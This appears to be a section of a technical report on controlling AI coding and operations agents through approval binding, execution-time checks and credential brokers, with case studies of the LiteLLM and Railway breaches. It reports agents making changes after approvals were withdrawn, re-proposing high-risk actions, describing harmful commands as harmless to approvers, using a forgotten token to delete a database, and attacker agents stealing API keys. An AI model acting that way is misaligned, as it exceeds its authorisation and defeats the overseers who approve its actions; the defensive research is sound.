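Coding agents often write their own approval prompts, so a misled agent can describe a harmful command as a harmless one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a separate program that intercepts the real action, describes it to the approver and ties the approval to the action's digest. If the program can't work out what the action would do, it must tell the approver. Bybit's signers needed a similar check, because the website they used showed them a different transaction from the one they signed.

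Weng's prototype shows how hard this is for computer commands. It allowed 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary tools without asking for approval, all of them through tools on its trusted list. It also asked for approval in 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal use, mostly because it could not determine what the command would do. A longer trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through.

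The design needs both the interception and the protected screen, but the prototype includes neither. The method should work better for payments and releases than for commands, because software can read an amount or a recipient without working out what a program will do.

Recommendations differ on whether to show approvers the agent's own explanation. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, while Weng would show it only if it is labeled as untrusted. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared a trusted description of the action with and without the agent's explanation. But the approvers were language models, so the experiment does not show which version works better for people. Until someone tests this with people, the firm should put the verified facts first and clearly mark the explanation as the agent's.

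### Using one approval twice

Suppose a person approves a $500 transfer. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. The agent can't reuse a single-use token, but the service may treat the second request as new and issue another one.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents propose a high-risk action again when they can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded. The test gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain, for example by losing the confirmation or letting the request time out. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs where the confirmation was lost. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, because every run in the test included some disruption.

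One solution is a permanent record that links each approval to the action and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request maps to the existing record and gets no new permission. If the service crashes during a payment, it retries with the same identifying number so that the payment company can recognise the repeat. This design blocked every duplicate in the test. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping the record and needs no special token. The payment company must honour the number, or it may still pay twice.

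For signatures the problem is smaller, because a second signature on the same file gives an attacker nothing new.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

An approval can also become invalid before the agent uses it. Suppose the developer notices a bug at 2:05 p.m. and withdraws the approval. If the system checks only the file's digest, the agent could still publish at 2:10 because the file has not changed.

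Santos-Grueiro's design checks the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the change, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change. The change goes through only if the approval is still in force and matches the exact action, the facts it was based on still hold, any earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled the agent's part of the work.

A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose a manager gave approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket, which is now at version 8. The manager also gave approval 4 for version 8 but has since withdrawn it. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, but it must refuse because no live approval covers version 8.

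To see what agents do without such a check, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows in how many runs the agent finished the task by making a change that was no longer authorised.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice given |
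|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding runs its provider refused) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

A notice helped every model, but it can't help if someone withdraws the approval after the model last checks it. In a separate test on coding tasks, when the service checked only the files, the first three models published all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn. When the service also checked the approval at publication, they published none of them to production. In 11 of those 12 runs, they published to a separately approved staging area instead, as their instructions allowed. The absence of unauthorised releases follows from the design, since the service refuses exactly what the study counts as unauthorised. The more useful finding is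 how often capable models published withdrawn releases when the service didn't check the approval.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, but it can create more work for approvers. In another test, people had approved two changes for the same version of a ticket, and all five models tried to make them together. The first change created a new version, so the service refused the second until someone approved it again.

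He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply a similar check to cloud systems. Agents hold no credentials that can change production. A separate service reviews each proposal and signs a certificate for the exact operation, target and values. When the agent asks to go ahead, the broker checks that:

- the certificate is genuine, current and unused;
- the request matches it;
- nobody has revoked it or changed the policy behind it;
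- the target system has not changed in a way that matters.

The broker then obtains a temporary credential and makes the change. If an agent has approval to open a firewall port for a network that someone has since shut down, the last check stops the change.

In tests by He and Yu, the broker refused all 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, including requests that did not match their certificates. It added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to firewall changes on AWS. Most of the AWS delay came from looking up the firewall's current state. Neither delay would matter for a weekly release.

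The broker leaves a longer gap than Santos-Grueiro's design. It refreshes its revocation data every five seconds, and in tests it kept accepting revoked certificates for an average of 2.6 seconds and at most 5.2. It also looks up the target's state in a separate step before making the change. A firm usually can't add its own check inside a cloud provider's system, so some delay between the two steps may be unavoidable there.

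In He and Yu's system, automated reviewers decide whether a change is a good idea. The broker does not check their judgment, so it will carry out a harmful change if they approve it. A firm could require a person's approval before issuing a certificate, but the broker would still carry out a harmful change that the person approved by mistake. The design also requires production systems to reject every change that does not come through the broker, except those made through a separate emergency route for people.

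## What happens when the broker is bypassed, attacked or unavailable?

The main objection to a broker is that it gathers secrets in one place. If the accounting firm moves its tokens and passwords from its agents' configuration files into a single service, an attacker who breaks into that service can take them all.

Some invented numbers show when the move is still worthwhile. Suppose the firm runs agents on 20 machines, each holding five secrets that no other machine has, and each machine has a 5% chance of a break-in during the year. On average, the firm will lose

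20 × 0.05 × 5 = 5 secrets

a year. A broker that holds all 100 secrets and has a 1% chance of a break-in will lose an average of

0.01 × 100 = 1 secret

a year. By this measure the broker is better as long as a break-in there is less likely than on a typical agent's machine. But the average of one secret really means a 1% chance of losing all 100, and a thief who has them all can combine them. Attackers also have more reason to target the broker, so the firm has to work to keep that chance at 1%.

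The calculation also understates the risk of scattering secrets, because it assumes that each machine holds different ones and that break-ins are independent. If all 20 machines held a copy of the same repository token, the chance of it being stolen within a year would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One piece of malware can also reach many machines on the same day, as happened to LiteLLM users in March 2026.

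### The two LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to language models. A company's programs send requests to the gateway, which adds the right AI provider's API key and forwards them. It works much like a proxy broker, and one gateway can hold keys for many providers.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, for about 40 minutes on 24 March. These versions searched the machines that installed them for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what they found to the attackers. The maintainers believe the compromise began with a security scanner in their build process. Some victims may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other agent tools install it automatically.

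Nobody has a firm count of what the attackers took. Hartman repeats an estimate that the wider campaign, which included LiteLLM, took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. These figures measure different things, and a company's domain can appear in stolen data even if nobody broke into its systems.

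Hartman uses the attack to show the danger of concentrating permanent keys in one process. The attack only partly supports that argument, because the malware took whatever secrets it found on each machine, including secrets that were scattered rather than concentrated. Customers who ran the project's official gateway image were unaffected because the image fixed the exact version of every package it used.

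The second attack, in October, targeted the concentrated keys more directly. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the cause. On 27 May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM agent platform. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave owner-level access to every repository.

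The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and, on 21 October, used one to trigger a malicious release and another to approve it. The release was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times in that period. The malware searched the machine and also queried the gateway's database for its stored provider keys. In a list of its own incidents, LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

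The project had tightened its release process after March, but the attacker bypassed much of that work with a forgotten master key and an overly broad token. A broker could have given the platform a narrow, short-lived token instead. The master key would still have let the attacker in, but the attacker would have had no owner's token to steal.

### Agents that hunt for keys

Attackers now use agents to look for gateways. ARTEX, the attack framework behind some of the searches for leaked GitHub secrets described earlier, also ran campaigns against gateways. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' operating memory, including records of the campaigns they were working on.

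In the largest campaign, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents took API keys from AI applications on the public internet, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more. Columbus Post reports that the attackers favoured gateways because one could hold keys for several providers. They looked for weaknesses such as default administrator passwords and configuration files left open to the public.

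The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stresses that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved outside its monitoring. An agent's note that it stole a key, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", is weak evidence of what the agent did, though the records are better evidence of what the attackers wanted.

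Google's researchers found that an attacker had used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The agents ran inside a victim's cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses and would have passed a rule that releases secrets only to the owner's network. The researchers also found an exposed server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, but the count may include secrets that no longer worked.

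### Railway's October breach

On 20 and 21 October 2026, an outsider broke into Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's database, and decrypted Railway customers' secrets. The break-in was unrelated to the deletion in April, when PocketOS's own agent used a valid token.

Railway stores environment variables for its customers, including the API keys their applications use, and supplies them when it builds and runs those applications. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, the company's own account, give the sequence:

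| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 07:28 | The attacker gets out of the isolation around a customer build and reads a credential belonging to Railway's build servers |
| 13:58 | An alert about unusual calls reaches the engineer on duty |
| 17:03 | Railway stops all builds |
| 17:28 | Railway revokes and replaces the credential, and later restarts builds |
| 21 October, 07:22 | Railway stops builds again |
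| 09:24 | Railway removes the attacker from its systems |
| 20:19 | Railway cancels every user session and token |
| 22 October, 22:49 | Builds are running again for all customers |

The stolen credential was meant only for finishing builds, for example by storing the completed files. Several systems rejected it, but an internal system that schedules build tasks accepted it as a trusted client's. That system gave the attacker the histories of 353 builds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The attacker also used the credential to copy Railway's source code.

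Replacing the credential came too late, because the attacker could study the code without it. The code revealed a misconfigured identity setting in Railway's deployment process. The attacker used this setting to reach a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables.

The attacker decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* notes that this is not a confirmed count. The attacker also took 1,852 users' tokens for outside accounts such as GitHub. Railway estimates that unauthorised use of the stolen AI keys cost about $740,000, and has promised to cover what the AI providers do not refund.

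Railway describes the response as a contest between its agents and the attacker's. iTnews reports that Railway has not published its evidence that the attacker used AI models, but the failed checks would have mattered just as much against a human attacker. The scheduling system should have rejected a credential meant for other systems, and the deployment process should not have provided a path to the decryption credential.

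### Closing the other routes

A broker has little effect if the agent can reach the same service another way. Hartman requires that the agent's machine have no network connection to the vault where the broker keeps its secrets, no permission to read them and no access to files that contain them. The accounting firm would have to search its machines for old tokens and cancel each one, since an agent could find a forgotten copy, as the one at PocketOS did.

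Hartman also recommends that the network block agents from calling protected services directly, because a misled agent may bypass the broker. This fits the proxy design, in which a firewall can let only the proxy reach GitHub. It conflicts with the minted tokens that Hartman otherwise prefers, because an agent has to call GitHub directly to use one. That connection would be encrypted, so the firewall couldn't distinguish a minted token from an old one.

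A firm that uses minted tokens has to rely on the service's log instead, comparing it with the broker's to find calls made with a token the broker never issued. If GitHub's log shows such a call, somebody has found or created another credential. The comparison comes after the call, so it is a poor defence against a deletion. For operations the firm can't undo, it should use a proxy and block every other route.

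Railway's scheduling system shows that internal services need the same care. Each service should check that a credential is genuine and was issued for that service. According to Biometric Update, NIST advises issuing credentials when agents need them, restricting each credential to its intended recipient and letting it expire when the need ends.

### Limiting what one break-in yields

Separating the component that decides on access from the one that delivers credentials helps, because an attacker who takes over the first gets no secrets. Encrypting stored secrets helps only if the attacker can't also reach the means to decrypt them. At Railway, one intruder reached both the encrypted secrets and the means to decrypt them. In the Key Vault intrusion, the attackers' account could read the secrets and change the rules on who could read them.

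A stricter decryption service might have reduced Railway's loss. If 100,000 workspaces are 1.85% of the total, Railway has about 5.4 million, so its normal traffic is probably too heavy for a simple hourly cap on decryptions to catch an attacker. The service could instead decrypt a workspace's variables only while Railway is building or starting an application there. An attacker who controlled the deployment process could fake a build or start, but would have to do so for each workspace and would leave a record each time.

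The accounting firm could also run more than one broker. If the service that holds test passwords is separate from the one that requests release signatures, breaking into the first does not give an attacker access to the second. Separate brokers cost more to maintain, and the separation fails if the same administrator's login opens both. METR made a similar change after an outsider stole its API key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR now keeps its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems.

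### Decoy credentials

Hartman wants the broker to raise an alert and end the session as soon as anything tries to use a decoy, such as the made-up payroll password described earlier.

Defenders have to respond quickly because attackers' agents test the credentials they find almost immediately. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an agent that connected to one of Amazon's decoy tool servers. It took the fake cloud credentials, tested them within ten seconds, and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon is only moderately confident that no person was directing it. Either way, waiting for an engineer to respond to an alarm would have been too slow. At Railway, three and a half hours passed between the alert and the replacement of the stolen credential.

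Decoys can also show where a leak happened. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the security researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million requests to AI services and included fake secrets such as cloud keys. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so if someone later used it, Moore could tell which route had leaked it. He found signs of compromise at three or more hosting companies, and strangers used some keys within hours. The accounting firm could trace leaks the same way by putting a different decoy in each agent's files, in the vault and in the log store.

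A decoy credential works only if it looks like something the attacker wants. The Railway attacker searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, so a fake payroll password would probably have gone unnoticed. A decoy named like an AI key might have been taken, but it would have raised an alarm only once the attacker tried it, and only if the provider reported the attempt.

### Logs the broker cannot alter

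After a break-in, the firm must find out which secrets the attacker used. According to Help Net Security, the intruder in LiteLLM's October attack used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release process, which limited what investigators could see. Railway's build logs survived, and its engineers used them to reconstruct the attacker's requests.

Hartman puts the broker's log in a separate system, to which the broker can add entries but not change or remove them. A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each entry *eₙ* gets a digest that also covers the digest before it:

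*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *eₙ*)

If someone alters entry 500, its digest changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate those digests or delete the most recent entries, so the firm should save the latest digest somewhere else every few minutes. It can then detect changes by checking the log against the saved digest, but it needs a separate copy of the log to restore what was removed.

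A broker's log needs to record the agent's identity, the request's digest, the decision, the scope and the approver, but never the credential itself. LiteLLM disclosed in March that a fault in its gateway could write login headers, including readable API keys, into spending records and monitoring data, where anyone with access could have used the keys.

### Rapid revocation

A broker makes it easier to replace secrets because it has a list of them. Without one, the firm has to search for copies. Cloudflare had to do this in 2025 after thieves broke into Salesloft, which supplied its website's chat agent, and used the agent's credentials to access customer support records at hundreds of companies (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after it ended. It searched its stolen records and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced, though it saw no sign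 of misuse.

If someone steals a token, the accounting firm should first have the broker stop issuing tokens to the affected agent and cancel those still in use. If the thief may have reached the vault, the firm also has to replace the permanent credentials there. It should then try the old ones to confirm that the service rejects them. A test like that in May would have exposed LiteLLM's failure to revoke a key it had recorded as needing revocation.

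Delay can be expensive even when no data is lost. Google's researchers reported that some victims of stolen AI access incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, according to iTnews. A spending limit at the broker reduces that cost only if the thief has to go through the broker. A thief with a stolen provider key can bypass the broker, so the limit for that key has to be at the provider.

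### When part of the broker stops working

A broker can also fail without an attacker. A fail-closed service refuses requests when it can't make a required check, while a fail-open one lets them through. METR lost its key because an application failed open when its login check broke. Hartman sets out what should happen when each part of the broker is unavailable:

| What is unavailable | What the broker does | Effect on the accounting firm |
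|---|---|---|
| The policy service, which decides on requests | Refuses all requests | Agents get no new tokens |
| The vault or the delivering component | Cannot issue anything | The same |
| The log | Refuses all requests, because it could not record them | The same, though everything else works |
| The approval service | Continues with low-risk requests and refuses those that need a person | Agents can propose fixes but not publish releases |
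| The identity service | Accepts no new sessions, but existing ones last until they expire | Agents already at work can continue for up to an hour |

The broker should refuse requests when it can't write to its log, because an attacker who could switch off the log and keep the broker running could use it without leaving a trace. This is the rule a firm is most likely to resent, since the broker could still make a sound decision without the log. A small local queue holding a few minutes of entries would keep short faults from stopping work. The broker should still refuse requests once the queue is full, and should never queue the record of a signature or a key release.

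The broker's design determines how quickly an outage affects agents. If the broker issues 60-second tokens, an agent can keep working for up to a minute after the broker fails, but an agent that calls through a proxy broker fails on its next call.

Requiring every part to work makes outages more common. If the policy service, delivering component, vault and log each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work together

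0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6%

of the time. Over a year, that leaves about 35 hours in which agents can't get a token, compared with under nine hours if only one part were needed. Running a second copy of each part would cut the 35 hours to about two minutes if the copies failed independently.

Running extra copies of a gateway often doesn't prevent outages, because the copies share the same software and the same database. In April 2026, a fault in LiteLLM's gateway turned brief database failures into complete outages, LiteLLM reports. When the database stopped responding, the gateway froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and its supervising software treated it as dead and shut it down. A second copy connected to the same database would have frozen too. In September, a fault in recording failed requests used up the memory of one customer's gateways, and thousands of requests failed.

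Refusing requests can also do harm. If a bad release has reached the accounting firm's customers and the broker is down, the firm may be unable to withdraw it. If someone has stolen a token, a broker that refuses every request might also refuse to revoke it. The firm should therefore keep the operations that stop things, such as revoking a token or pausing a release, on a separate route that works during an outage. These operations can interrupt legitimate work, but they give an attacker no new access.

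### Emergency access

An outage on the afternoon of a release puts pressure on whoever runs the broker. An engineer can get the agent working again in a minute by pasting a permanent token into its configuration file. If nobody removes the token the next day, the firm is left with a secret that the broker doesn't track. Hartman lists such undocumented workarounds as a high-severity threat and treats them as a management problem that technology can't fully solve.

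After March, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish LiteLLM releases. Early in the week of the October attack, the team temporarily widened those rights so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The exception was reasonable, since customers presumably wanted the fixes quickly and the team still required two engineers, but it removed the only check that depended on a physical device. The attacker then needed only stolen tokens, which work from anywhere.

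Hartman allows emergency "break-glass" access if two people authorise it together. This access bypasses the policy service but is still logged, ends after 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterwards. The two people should each use a physical security key, since at LiteLLM one attacker used two stolen tokens to pass for two engineers. The agent should not be able to start the process, and a person should carry out the urgent step where possible.

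This route helps only if the policy service or the approver has failed. It can't deliver a credential from a vault that is down or write to a log that is down. For those cases, the firm could keep a few emergency credentials offline, in a safe that takes two people to open, and replace each one after use. Every extra copy is another thing to steal, so this makes sense for the account that can restore the vault but not for an ordinary repository token.

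The 30-minute limit also offers little protection for signing, because customers' computers may accept a signature for years. Emergency access should not let anyone sign a release without a registered digest. If the signing service is down, customers can usually wait a day for a bug fix, but an urgent security fix is harder because they are exposed while they wait. The firm could have two people review the finished program and sign it with a spare device, so that the content is still checked while the service is down.

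Railway halted builds a second time despite the disruption to customers, and more than 39 hours passed before builds were running again for all of them. UA.News' *Railway urges key rotation after cyberattack* cites TechCrunch's report that the suspension effectively froze customers' websites and applications. Most of those customers had probably lost nothing to the attacker. But Railway had first restarted builds on the evening of 20 October without knowing that the attacker still had a copy of the source code.

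The accounting firm can reduce the pressure for exceptions by deciding in advance which work can wait and by counting how often staff use emergency access. If staff need it every week, the firm should repair the broker or correct its rules before considering a longer emergency window.
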